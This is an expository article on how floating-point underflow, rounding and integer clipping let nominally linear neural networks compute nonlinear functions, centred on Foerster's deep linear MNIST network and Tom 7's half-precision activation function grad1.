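# Trained neural networks that use floating-point arithmetic to compute

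## How computer arithmetic differs from real-number arithmetic

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets gradually. Most networks consist of layers. A linear layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights and usually adds a constant list, called the bias. A simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, sits between the linear layers and may, for example, replace every negative number with zero. Researchers describe these operations using real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but computers carry them out in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest.

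The difference is usually a small error around the seventh decimal digit, but in a few cases it matters much more. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes the best-known example, a network with linear layers and no activation functions. Such a network could compute only linear functions in real-number arithmetic, but it learned a nonlinear one using floating-point arithmetic.

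### Why stacked linear layers collapse into one

Take two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and an input x. The first layer produces W₁x and the second multiplies the result by W₂. Matrix multiplication is associative, so

W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x.

The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so one layer with that matrix computes the same function as the two layers. This is still true with biases, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is again one matrix and one bias. Repeating this step reduces a hundred layers to one. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) states that depth gives no extra expressive power to a deep linear network, which is a stack of linear layers with no activation function between them.

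In real-number arithmetic, a network of linear layers cannot compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise, whatever its weights or depth. Any function f made of one matrix and one bias satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), because the inputs on each side have the same sum. For exclusive-or, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

Saxe and colleagues were interested instead in how these networks learn. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly nudges the weights to reduce the error. In a deep linear network it follows a complicated path, with long plateaus and sudden improvements. Each added layer changes that path, even though extra layers don't expand the set of functions the network can represent. So explaining how a network learned doesn't necessarily explain what it computes after training.

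The one-line proof of collapse relies on the associative law of multiplication and the distributive law. Floating-point arithmetic obeys neither exactly, so it matters how large the errors are and which numbers produce them.

### What float32 can store

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant bits and an exponent. The float32 format, for a long time the default in machine learning, spends 1 bit on the sign, 8 on the exponent and 23 on the fraction. Write s for the sign bit, E for the exponent field read as a whole number, and f for the fraction bits. For E between 1 and 254 the value is

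(−1)ˢ × 1.f × 2^(E−127).

The 1 before the point is implicit and not stored, so 23 stored bits give 24 significant bits. NVIDIA's *Precision and Performance* (2022), a white paper on the company's graphics processors (GPUs), uses −192 as an example. It equals −1 × 1.5 × 2⁷, so the sign bit is 1, the exponent field holds 134 and the fraction is .5.

Numbers of this kind are not evenly spaced. Between 1 and 2 the neighbours lie 2⁻²³ apart, between 2 and 4 they lie 2⁻²² apart, and the spacing doubles again at each power of two. The IEEE 754 standard, which nearly all current processors follow, requires each basic operation to behave as if the machine had first found the exact result and then rounded it. By default it rounds to the nearest available number, and a tie goes to the neighbour whose last bit is zero. Higham's *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002), a chapter of a standard textbook on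 numerical error, puts the resulting guarantee as

computed result = exact result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ 2⁻²⁴ in float32.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, rounding normally changes the result of an operation by at most six parts in a hundred million. If these were the only errors, a deep linear network would usually stay very close to linear, and it is hard to see how training could use the slight nonlinearity that remained.

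The guarantee fails for very small results. The smallest normal number, given by the lowest exponent the formula above allows, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. When the exponent field is zero, the implicit leading bit becomes 0 and the value is 0.f × 2⁻¹²⁶. These values, called subnormal numbers, fill the gap between zero and 2⁻¹²⁶ in equal steps of 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so smaller ones have fewer significant bits.

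Other formats divide their bits differently. Float64 has more range and precision than float32. Of the two 16-bit formats common in machine learning, bf16 has the same exponent range as float32 but less precision, while float16 is more precise than bf16 but has a smaller range.

| Format | Significant bits | Smallest normal number | Spacing of subnormals | Largest number that vanishes when added to 1 |
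|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 2⁻¹⁰²² | 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ | 2⁻⁵³ |
| float32 | 24 | 2⁻¹²⁶ | 2⁻¹⁴⁹ | 2⁻²⁴ |
| float16 | 11 | 2⁻¹⁴ | 2⁻²⁴ | 2⁻¹¹ |
| bf16 | 8 | 2⁻¹²⁶ | 2⁻¹³³ | 2⁻⁸ |

### Underflow and flush-to-zero

Underflow occurs when a result is too small for the normal range. IEEE 754 prescribes gradual underflow, in which the result becomes the nearest subnormal number. Before the standard, most mainframes replaced the result with zero by default, according to Oracle's numerical documentation.

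That practice is still available as a setting called flush-to-zero, because subnormal numbers can slow a processor down. The setting is often on by default. According to Intel's *ftz, Qftz* (2026), the company's C++ compiler turns it on at every optimization level except the lowest. NVIDIA's compiler keeps subnormals by default and flushes them in its "fast mode". OpenAI reports that in 2017 the machine-learning library TensorFlow compiled its own operations with flushing on, while the NVIDIA library that handled the matrix multiplications left it off, so a single program could treat subnormals both ways.

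With flush-to-zero on, nothing lies between 0 and 2⁻¹²⁶, yet just above 2⁻¹²⁶ the neighbours are only 2⁻¹⁴⁹ apart. The hole around zero is therefore 2²³ times as wide as the next gap, or more than eight million times. (OpenAI's post gives the ratio as 2²⁰, which is a slip.)

An example from the same post shows how the hole affects addition. The numbers to be added are 2.5 min, −1.6 min and 1 min, where min is 2⁻¹²⁶. Their exact sum is 1.9 min.

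- Add the first two and the exact result is 0.9 min. That is below min, so the machine replaces it with 0. Adding 1 min gives **min**.
- Add the last two and the exact result is −0.6 min, which also becomes 0. Adding 2.5 min gives **2.5 min**.

Neither answer is close to the correct value of 1.9 min. The whole discrepancy comes from flushing subnormals to zero. With subnormals enabled, the machine can represent both 0.9 min and −0.6 min as subnormal numbers, so both orders give 1.9 min, apart from the tiny rounding error introduced when 1.6 min was first stored.

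Flush-to-zero is a nonlinear function: it returns 0 for any input smaller in magnitude than min and returns every other input unchanged. Doubling the input of a linear function doubles its output, but doubling an input of 0.6 min changes the output of flush-to-zero from 0 to 1.2 min. Flush-to-zero can therefore serve as an activation function with a dead zone around zero, even though nobody wrote it into the network. It has this effect only at a scale of about 10⁻³⁸, and the numbers inside an ordinary network are not nearly that small unless someone deliberately scales them down.

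### Absorption and reduction order

Absorption is the loss of a small number when a machine adds it to a much larger one. It can happen even when neither number is extremely large or small. In float32, for example, the exact sum of 1 and 2⁻²⁵ is only a quarter of the way from 1 to the next available number, 1 + 2⁻²³, so it rounds back to 1. Float64 can represent the same sum exactly.

In float32, under the default rounding, adding a positive number to 1 leaves 1 unchanged if the number is at most 2⁻²⁴, which is half the spacing just above 1. At exactly 2⁻²⁴ there is a tie, which rounds to 1. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey et al., 2025) states that any number below 2⁻²³ leaves 1 unchanged. This is wrong for numbers between 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²³. For example, adding 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ to 1 gives 1 + 2⁻²³. The error does not affect the paper's main point that the smaller term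 disappears completely when the difference in size is large enough.

Losses like this can accumulate. If a machine starts from 1 and adds 2⁻²⁵ to it 2²⁰ times (about a million), the total is still 1. If it adds the small numbers together first, they come to 2⁻⁵, or 0.03125, and adding 1 then gives 1.03125. The results differ only because of the reduction order, which is the order in which the machine adds the terms of a long sum.

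The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. The sum (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The post also takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, adds them in ten thousand random orders, and gets 102 different totals.

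Every linear layer consists of such sums, and the person who writes the network does not normally choose their order. NVIDIA's white paper computes the dot product of two four-element vectors in three ways, all of which comply with the standard. The exact answer begins 0.05595875284. A plain loop gives 0.0559588074, a loop that rounds once per multiply-and-add gives 0.0559587515, and adding the products in pairs gives 0.0559587478. The result also depends on the hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the matrix units on NVIDIA's GPUs cut off bits instead of rounding to nearest while they accumulate a sum, and that the details vary between generations and are not officially documented.

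For a fixed program, machine and batch size (the number of requests handled together), rounding is usually a fixed function of the input. Thinking Machines multiplied the same pair of matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got the same bits every time. In the language-model servers its post examines, the bits change with the batch size, because a different batch size can lead the software to split up its sums differently. Training can build on an error that recurs in the same form, which would be much harder if the error were random.

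### Integers that clip

Many deployed networks use 8-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers, because integers take less memory to store and less computation to multiply. Integer arithmetic also differs from real arithmetic, most visibly through saturation, in which a result outside the format's range becomes the largest or smallest value the format can hold. The specification of ONNX, a common file format for networks, fully defines this behaviour for its *QuantizeLinear* operation. Signed 8-bit results are clipped to the range from −128 to 127, and halfway cases round to the nearest even integer. Saturation is at least as nonlinear as flush-to-zero, and it occurs at the scale of the numbers the network handles. But saturation is part of the operation's written definition, whereas flush-to-zero depends on a compiler setting that is not part of the network's description.

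Integer addition also involves no rounding, so the order of a sum doesn't matter as long as nothing overflows. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, tested this by running 8-bit versions of two standard image classifiers on Raspberry Pi computers with two different ARM processors. They used 500 images for each classifier, and every output matched byte for byte. A 32-bit accumulator can add roughly 131,000 products of 8-bit numbers without overflowing, far more than any layer in those networks requires.

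The order of addition matters again if clipping happens partway through a sum. In saturating 8-bit arithmetic, adding 100, 100 and −100 from left to right gives 27, because 100 + 100 clips to 127, while adding them from right to left gives 100. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra trace a real discrepancy to this effect. An instruction on Intel-type processors adds products in pairs and clips each pair's sum at 32,767, so 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 gives 32,767 instead of 36,900. Different versions of the software pair the products differently, so they clip different pairs.

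### Marr's levels and two tests

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed explaining an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes, what algorithm it uses, and what physical system runs the algorithm. A shop till, for example, computes a total, and it may use decimal or binary addition and run on gears or transistors. People usually assume that they can describe the algorithm of a till or a neural network without mentioning the hardware. A network's description consists of its layers and weights, and anyone who runs it on another machine expects it to compute the same function.

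In practice that expectation holds only approximately. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), documentation for a widely used machine-learning library, does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results across processors or even across releases of the library. Engineers tolerate the differences because they regard them as noise, not as part of the algorithm. That view does not fit a deep linear network that computes a nonlinear function, because its layers and weights, read as real-number algebra, describe a different function from the one it computes.

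Arithmetic may matter to a trained network in two ways, each with its own test. The finished network's function may depend on the arithmetic that runs it, or the arithmetic may have influenced only which weights training produced and have no special role once they are in place.

The **re-execution test** runs the same trained weights under different arithmetic and checks whether the function changes. If a deep linear network's nonlinearity comes from flush-to-zero, running it with subnormals enabled, or in float64, should give a function very close to the single matrix W₂W₁. Float64 is convenient because it can store every float32 number exactly, which leaves the weights unchanged. Converting to bf16 or 8-bit integers changes the weights as well as the arithmetic, so either could cause a different result.

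The test also needs a standard for what counts as a change, which could be any difference in the output bits or only a difference in the result the network is used to produce. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran a small float32 image classifier on one processor with two sets of numerical routines. The outputs differed on all 1,000 test images, agreeing on average in about 15 of the 23 fraction bits, but the predicted label was the same for every image.

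The **retraining test** retrains a network with different arithmetic to see whether the outcome changes. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on modular addition and found that progress on unseen examples stopped earlier when the softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities, ran in float32 than when it ran in float64. They attribute this to softmax collapse, an absorption error that makes part of the training signal exactly zero. According to PyTorch's documentation, underflow may also keep some models trained in float16 from converging on certain AMD processors, which flush float16 subnormals to zero in matrix operations.

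In either case, the finished network may not need the arithmetic it was trained in. Weights that stopped improving because of a float32 error may well compute almost the same function in float64. Conversely, a network might lose its ability when run in float64, even though a new training run in float64 reaches the same accuracy in a different way. Establishing a retraining result also takes more than one run, because a difference in the last bit early in training can grow until two runs end up with different weights, whether or not the rounding had a specific effect.

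## A linear network that classified digits by using underflow

Jakob Foerster, who wrote OpenAI's 2017 post, tested his idea on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Researchers train a classifier on 60,000 of the images and test it on the other 10,000. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so it enters the network as a list of 784 numbers. Foerster's network has three layers, which turn that list into 512 numbers, then another 512, then ten scores, one for each digit. The digit with the highest score is the network's answer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a bias, with no activation function between layers. The three layers have 669,706 weights and biases, but in real-number arithmetic they would reduce to one matrix and one bias with 7,850 entries in total.

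The only unusual thing in the code is the constant 2¹²⁵, about 4 × 10³⁷. The network divides the output of its first layer by this number, divides the later biases by it to match, and multiplies the final scores by it. These steps would cancel out in real-number arithmetic, but the division shrinks the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, to about 10⁻³⁸, where flush-to-zero in float32 replaces some of them with zero.

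OpenAI's post reports that a deep linear network trained with backpropagation, the usual way of calculating the gradient for gradient descent, classified 94% of the training images and 92% of the test images correctly. The same layers, with the activations scaled down and trained with evolution strategies, classified more than 99% of the training images and 96.7% of the test images correctly, reducing mistakes on the test images from about 800 to 330. Evolution strategies estimate a direction of improvement from the scores of randomly perturbed copies of the network.

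Foerster chose the constant that moved the activations into the underflow range, and he used evolution strategies because he expected backpropagation to fail there. The network he trained with backpropagation performed like any other linear classifier. People sometimes wrongly say that the network came to use underflow by accident during ordinary training.

### What the first layer computes

OpenAI's post explains the principle but doesn't derive the function each layer computes. The derivation below is based on a reading of the published code and the post's statement about compiler settings. Nobody has checked it against the activations of the running network.

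Let u be the value of one unit in the first layer before the division, that is, one entry of W₁x + b₁. It is a number of ordinary size, such as 0.3 or −2. Dividing by a power of two changes only the exponent, so the division is exact as long as the result stays in the normal range. The result falls below that range when

|u| / 2¹²⁵ < 2⁻¹²⁶, which means |u| < 1/2.

TensorFlow performs the division with flush-to-zero on, so in that case it returns 0. Multiplying the output by 2¹²⁵ again, to get back to the scale of u, gives the function

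T(u) = 0 if |u| < 1/2, and T(u) = u otherwise.

The constant sets the threshold: 2¹²⁴ would put it at 1/4, and 2¹²⁶ would put it at 1.

T is strongly nonlinear because its output jumps from 0 to 1/2 at the threshold. PyTorch offers almost the same function as an activation function called Hardshrink, with a default threshold of 0.5. The two differ only at ±1/2.

The threshold also affects many units. The code draws the first layer's starting weights at random with a standard deviation of √(2/784), or about 0.05. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical size of u on an average MNIST image is then just under 0.5. By a rough calculation, about 70% of the first layer's units output zero for such an image before training.

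Two units of this kind can compute exclusive-or, which no linear network can compute in real-number arithmetic. Let u₁ = x₁ + x₂ and u₂ = 0.4(x₁ + x₂), and let the output be T(u₁) − 2.5 T(u₂).

| Inputs | T(u₁) | u₂ | T(u₂) | Output | Output if the machine keeps subnormals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one is 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

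When exactly one input is 1, flush-to-zero removes the 0.4 and the output is 1. If the machine keeps subnormals, the 0.4 remains, the two terms cancel, and the output is 0 for every input, apart from rounding.

### Why the later layers work differently

The second layer didn't divide its activations, so its nonlinearity had to come from adding the bias. Before that step, a matrix multiplication multiplied the scaled-down activations by weights and summed 512 products for each unit. The NVIDIA library that performed the multiplication kept subnormals, so products far below 2⁻¹²⁶ still counted towards the sum. TensorFlow then added the bias using its own addition operation, which had flush-to-zero on and returned 0 if the total was smaller in magnitude than 2⁻¹²⁶.

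The second layer therefore also has a dead zone between −1/2 and 1/2 on the scale of u, which applies to the complete sum. The third layer works the same way, so any final score between −1/2 and 1/2 becomes exactly 0.

This depends on the matrix multiplication keeping subnormals. The second layer's starting weights are typically 1/16 in size, so a single product usually falls below the threshold unless the activation is at least 8. A matrix multiplication that flushed subnormals would discard small partial sums before later terms could add to them, and its result would depend on the reduction order. Foerster's weights would then compute a different function, so their behavior depends on the mixture of settings in his program.

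The later layers' biases also have a dead zone. They start at zero and have no effect until they reach 1/2 in magnitude, because the code divides them by 2¹²⁵ in a TensorFlow operation, which turns anything smaller into zero. The first layer's bias avoids the problem because the code adds it before the division.

OpenAI's post also contains an error that involves this mixture. To show that floating-point arithmetic can break the distributive law, the post uses a = 0.4 min, b = 0.5 min and c = 1/min, where min is 2⁻¹²⁶. It gives (a + b)c = 0 but ac + bc = 0.9. Both a and b are below min, so a machine with flush-to-zero on could not store them, and both sides would be 0. With subnormals enabled, both sides would be 0.9. The example works only if the addition flushes subnormals and the multiplications accept them. A sound example is a = 1.5 min and b = −1.1 min, with the same c. Their sum, 0.4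 min, becomes zero, while ac + bc = 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4. Neither this error nor the post's wrong gap ratio affects the experiment.

### The same weights with subnormals enabled

Running the code again with subnormals enabled in every operation would test this reading of it. The smallest numbers are then 2⁻¹⁴⁹ apart, which on the scale of u is 2⁻¹⁴⁹ × 2¹²⁵ = 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. If the reading is right, the machine would round a value between −1/2 and 1/2 to the nearest multiple of 2⁻²⁴ instead of replacing it with zero.

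Each rounding of this kind is off by at most 2⁻²⁵. If the partial sums stayed below 1, then even 512 roundings in the same direction would shift a sum by only 2⁻¹⁶, or about 0.000015. The network should therefore compute almost exactly the same function as the single matrix W₃W₂W₁ with a single bias.

Its accuracy could be no better than a linear classifier's, except that tiny rounding errors might change how a few images are classified. It would probably be worse, because training never selected W₃W₂W₁ to classify digits well. In the exclusive-or example, the remaining matrix is zero.

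Running the weights in float64 should have the same effect, because values near 2⁻¹²⁵ are far above that format's lower limit of 2⁻¹⁰²². An even simpler test would be to change the constant in the code from 2¹²⁵ to 1 and keep the same weights, format and hardware. Scaling by a power of two causes no rounding in the normal range, so any change in the output would come from underflow. OpenAI's post reports none of these tests, and nobody appears to have published one since.

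### Why backpropagation leaves underflow out

Backpropagation goes backwards through a network's operations and multiplies their derivatives to find how the error changes with each weight. Machine-learning libraries automate this by storing a derivative rule for every operation, based on real-number algebra. For division by 2¹²⁵, the rule gives a slope of 1/2¹²⁵ for every input and doesn't account for flush-to-zero.

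On the scale of u, the library therefore assigns T a slope of 1 everywhere. The true slope is 0 inside the dead zone, 1 outside it, and undefined at ±1/2, where the function jumps.

OpenAI's post calls the libraries "blind" to these nonlinearities and concludes that training a network to exploit them by backpropagation would be difficult or impossible. The slopes are missing because of how the libraries work, but the conclusion about training is less certain. Backpropagation first runs the network forwards, then works backwards using the activations from that run, including the zeros that underflow produced, so only the slopes are wrong. Engineers who train networks with coarsely rounded values often use such wrong slopes on purpose, a technique called straight-through estimation, and many of these networks learn well. The post gives no separate result for backpropagation on the scaled-down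 network, so it isn't known how well that would have worked.

### How evolution strategies detect it

Evolution strategies need no derivative rules. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the standard form of the method. Put all the network's weights into one list μ, and let f(μ) be a score that is higher for better networks. Draw a list v of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, one for each weight, and score the network with the weights μ + σv, where σ sets the size of the perturbation. The estimated direction of improvement is

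(1/σ) E[v f(μ + σv)],

where E stands for the average over all possible draws of v. In practice, the computer averages over a finite number of draws. Each perturbation counts in proportion to its score, so the average points towards changes that went with high scores. The training procedure moves μ a short way in that direction and repeats the process.

Every score comes from running a perturbed network on the actual machine, so it includes the effects of flush-to-zero. The jump in T is not a problem either. Sarkar and colleagues explain that the formula gives the gradient of a blurred version of f, which is the average score of the perturbed networks. That average changes smoothly with μ even where f jumps.

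A case with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose that the score is simply T(μ) and that σ is 0.1.

| | μ = 0 | μ = 0.45 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True slope of T | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Slope from the library's rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimate from evolution strategies | about 0 | about 2.07 | about 1 |

At μ = 0.45, about 31% of the perturbed copies are above the threshold and score at least 0.5, while the others score 0. The estimate is large because a small increase in μ would move many more copies above the threshold. The true slope at μ = 0.45 is 0, which doesn't reflect the nearby jump, and the library's slope is 1, as it would be with no threshold.

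The perturbations must be large enough to push some values across the threshold. Sarkar and colleagues prove that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows, the estimate approaches the true local slope, given some conditions on f, including that it is smooth near μ. For a network of Foerster's size, 1/√d is about 0.0012, but his post doesn't give σ. Smaller perturbations are enough in a real network than in the example with one weight, because the network's score averages over many images and hundreds of units, and some of their values are likely to lie close to a threshold.

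The method's main drawback is the number of networks it has to run. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes an MNIST network with 28,938 weights that reached 99% accuracy on held-out images, using 50,000 perturbed copies. Foerster's network has about 23 times as many weights, and his post doesn't include the number of copies he used. The smaller network had ordinary activation functions, so its result shows that evolution strategies can train a good digit classifier, but not that they can do so using underflow.

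Foerster is also a senior author of the paper in which Sarkar and colleagues train a language model that relies on clipping in 8-bit integers. The paper lists his 2017 network among designs unsuitable for backpropagation.

### How much a linear classifier could explain

Without a re-execution test, the evidence that Foerster's trained network is nonlinear is its accuracy. If no linear classifier can reach 99% on the MNIST training images, a network that does must compute a nonlinear function, even if the derivation of T is wrong in some detail.

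Published linear classifiers score well below that figure. *Softmax Classification*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library Knet, trains a single linear layer for 100 passes through the data and gets 92.8% on the training images and 91.8% on the test images. It describes the model as not flexible enough to fit the training data exactly. *Experimental observation on a low-rank tensor model for eigenvalue problems* (2023) reports about 92% for one linear layer and about 98% for a network with activation functions.

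A better training method would not help a linear classifier much if it minimized the same loss. With the usual classification loss, training a single linear layer is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A deep linear network with Foerster's layer sizes can represent exactly the same functions as one layer, so it has the same lowest possible loss. Therefore, 94% is probably close to the training accuracy at that minimum.

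However, the lowest loss doesn't always give the fewest mistakes, because the loss also penalizes correct answers with low confidence. Evolution strategies can maximize accuracy directly, and OpenAI's post doesn't specify which score Foerster used. If he used accuracy, part of the improvement might have come from the change of objective. But to match his result, a linear classifier would still have to cut its training mistakes from about 3,600 to fewer than 600, and there is no evidence in the published figures that a different objective could do that.

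The exact limit is unknown. In *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, Hajnal (2026) used linear programming to check whether a flat boundary could separate all the training images of one digit from all those of another, for each of the 45 pairs of digits. Seven of the pairs have no such boundary: it cannot separate 3 from 2, 5 or 8, nor 8 from 2 or 5, nor 9 from 4 or 7.

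A linear classifier that made no mistakes on the training images would separate every pair of digits, with the boundary where the two digits' scores are equal. Hajnal's result therefore rules out 100% training accuracy for a linear classifier. It excludes only accuracies above 99.995%, however, because each inseparable pair must contain at least one misclassified image, and three mistakes, on a 3, an 8 and a 9, would be enough for all seven pairs.

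The case against a linear explanation is therefore empirical but strong. Foerster's network did much better than the reported linear classifiers on both the training and test images, so memorizing the training set cannot account for the whole difference.

### The missing controls

Foerster changed the training method and the scale of the activations together. OpenAI's post doesn't state the scale for the backpropagation run, but its wording implies that the activations had their ordinary size. If so, the experiment fills two of the four cells in this table, which gives training accuracy first and test accuracy second.

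| | Ordinary activations | Activations divided by 2¹²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% / 92% | not reported |
| Evolution strategies | not reported | over 99% / 96.7% |

Training a network with evolution strategies and ordinary activations would show how much of the gain came from the training method and its score. If the argument from linear classifiers is right, accuracy should stay near 94% on the training images. Training a network with backpropagation and scaled-down activations would test Foerster's claim that backpropagation cannot use underflow. Both tests would require retraining, and neither could replace running the finished weights under different arithmetic.

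The post also leaves out the number of training runs, the number of perturbed copies and the length of training. A single lucky run is unlikely to explain such a large difference in accuracy, but the missing details make the experiment harder to repeat.

Underflow is still by far the best explanation. The code contains no nonlinear operation. Ordinary float32 rounding is far too small to correct thousands of mistakes, but flush-to-zero can remove a value of almost 1/2 on the scale of u. The evidence for the exact function T is weaker because it rests on the code and compiler settings that the post describes. The post includes the code that defines the network but not the training loop or trained weights, so anyone running the re-execution test would first have to train the network again.

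## Networks designed to use rounding or clipping as their nonlinearity

Foerster's network needed activations near 10⁻³⁸ and a program that flushed subnormals in some operations but not in others. Rounding can supply a nonlinearity with numbers of ordinary size, using only an addition and a subtraction. In float32, let

R(x) = (x + 12,582,912) − 12,582,912.

In exact arithmetic, adding 12,582,912 to x and then subtracting it would return x, but in float32 it rounds x to the nearest integer, with ties going to the even neighbour. The constant is 1.5 × 2²³, and neighbouring float32 numbers between 2²³ and 2²⁴ are exactly 1 apart, so the sum is rounded to a whole number. The subtraction is exact and adds no further rounding. The graph of R is therefore a staircase, with R(0.4) = 0, R(0.8) = 1 and R(2.5) = 2.

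The factor of 1.5 puts the constant in the middle of the range, so the trick works for positive and negative x up to about 4.2 million in magnitude. If the constant were 2²³, a negative x would take the sum below 2²³, where the numbers are 1/2 apart, so the steps for negative x would be half as wide.

One such staircase is enough for exclusive-or. The expression

x₁ + x₂ − 2R(0.4(x₁ + x₂))

gives 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 0 when both are 1. In real-number arithmetic the same expression is 0.2(x₁ + x₂), which is linear.

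The constant must match the number format. In float64, numbers near 12,582,912 are 2⁻²⁹ apart, so the steps shrink to about two billionths and R(x) is almost exactly x. A compiler can also remove the staircase by cancelling the two constants, if its settings let it rearrange floating-point operations by the rules of real-number algebra.

Like Foerster's dead zone, R is awkward to train because its true slope is 0 on each of its steps, while a machine-learning library would use 1. Backpropagation needs a nonlinear function whose slope doesn't fall to 0.

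### Murphy's half-precision activation function

The computer scientist Tom Murphy VII, writing as Tom 7 (2023), built neural networks that use rounding as their nonlinearity and described them in *GradIEEEnt half decent*, published with its source code. The paper appears in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2023*, the proceedings of a humorous conference at Carnegie Mellon University. It is written as a joke throughout, but Murphy trained and tested real networks. He allowed activation functions only to add constants and multiply by constants, and he worked in float16 (half precision) because its rounding is coarse.

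His main function, grad1, multiplies x 500 times by 0.99951171875 (1 − 1/2048), the largest float16 number below 1. It then multiplies the result by 1.3232421875 so that an input of 1 gives an output of 1. In exact arithmetic, the function would equal about 1.0365x, a straight line.

Murphy shows that the line bends in float16 but doesn't derive its shape, which follows from the spacing of the numbers. Between 1/2 and 1, neighbouring float16 numbers are 1/2048 apart. In exact arithmetic, one multiplication would lower x by x/2048, which in that range is between half a gap and a whole one, so rounding makes each multiplication lower x by exactly one gap. After 500 multiplications, an input of 1 has fallen to 1 − 500/2048 = 0.755859375, the value Murphy reports, whereas the exact answer is about 0.783. Between 1/4 and 1/2 the gaps are half as wide, so each multiplication lowers x by 1/4096.

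An input above about 0.744 stays above 1/2 for all 500 steps. Every such input loses the same amount, so the output rises as fast as the input. An input between 1/2 and 0.744 falls below 1/2 partway through, and each later step subtracts only the smaller amount. Lower inputs reach 1/2 sooner and so lose less in total, which brings the outputs closer together and halves the slope.

After the final multiplication, the two slopes are about 1.32 and 0.66. The same alternation between them repeats between each pair of neighbouring powers of two, down to about 0.00006, below which rounding leaves numbers unchanged. The function returns about 0.5 for 0.5, 0.66 for 0.744 and 1 for 1, so it falls up to 11% below a straight line.

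### How Murphy supplied the slope

Murphy wrote that he couldn't find a formula for the derivative of grad1, so he used tables. Float16 has only 65,536 bit patterns, so he computed grad1 for all of them and stored the results in 131,072 bytes. He then calculated the slopes numerically, smoothed them, and stored those too. He smoothed them because grad1 is also a staircase at the finest scale, where its true slope is often 0. Backpropagation then used a smoothed slope of the function the machine actually computed, which no library would have supplied automatically.

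The forward pass rounded to float16 after every operation, but the gradients and weights used float32 during training. Murphy also tried training entirely in half precision, which worked badly. The finished network needs only half-precision additions and multiplications by constants. Looking up grad1 in a stored table gives the same bits as the 501 multiplications, but faster.

Murphy also tested x + 64 − 64, a staircase with steps 1/16 wide for positive x and 1/32 wide for negative x. It has 49 different outputs between −1 and 1. Murphy says 25, but that is the count for x + 128 − 128. For this function he used a slope of 1 everywhere, as a library would.

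### Results on three tasks

Murphy trained the same network with different activation functions on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on chess positions. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. In chess, the network had to predict how Stockfish, a strong chess program, would evaluate a position. Accuracy is how often the network and Stockfish agreed on which side was winning, measured on about 100,000 positions outside the training set.

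The figures below come from the version of the paper that the Association for Computational Heresy printed. Leaky ReLU, a common activation function, multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Tanh and the logistic function are S-shaped curves.

| Activation function | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | 99.39% | 73.11% | 78.17% |
| tanh | 98.93% | 67.82% | 78.53% |
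| Logistic | 98.20% | 56.83% | 72.05% |
| grad1 | 97.29% | 53.56% | 78.92% |
| x + 64 − 64 | 82.66% | 43.60% | 75.41% |
| None | 81.96% | 41.07% | 75.98% |
| grad1, flattened | 39.19% | 30.58% | 58.19% |
| x + 64 − 64, flattened | 82.01% | 32.76% | 75.78% |
| None, flattened | 81.98% | 41.04% | 75.98% |

On the two image tasks, grad1 did worse than all three ordinary activation functions but much better than no activation function. On chess it came first, by less than half a percentage point. Small differences are weak evidence here, because the table appears to show one training run per entry and Murphy used his own training software, which he describes as much worse than the standard packages.

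The flattened rows are the most informative. For these, Murphy kept the trained weights, replaced each activation function with the straight line it would be without rounding, and multiplied the layers into one. This is very close to a re-execution test in exact arithmetic. The grad1 network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.29% to 39.19%, so its trained weights depended heavily on rounding. Flattening the network that had no activation function changed its accuracy by at most 0.03 points, so neither merging the layers nor rounding in the ordinary sums can explain the fall.

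The network with no activation function is a better linear baseline than a flattened network, but it is also weak. Ordinary linear classifiers get about 92% on MNIST, ten points more than Murphy's. He left the softmax out of the output layer to keep the linear networks strictly linear, and says this was a poor choice for classifying images. The grad1 network is still five points more accurate than ordinary linear classifiers.

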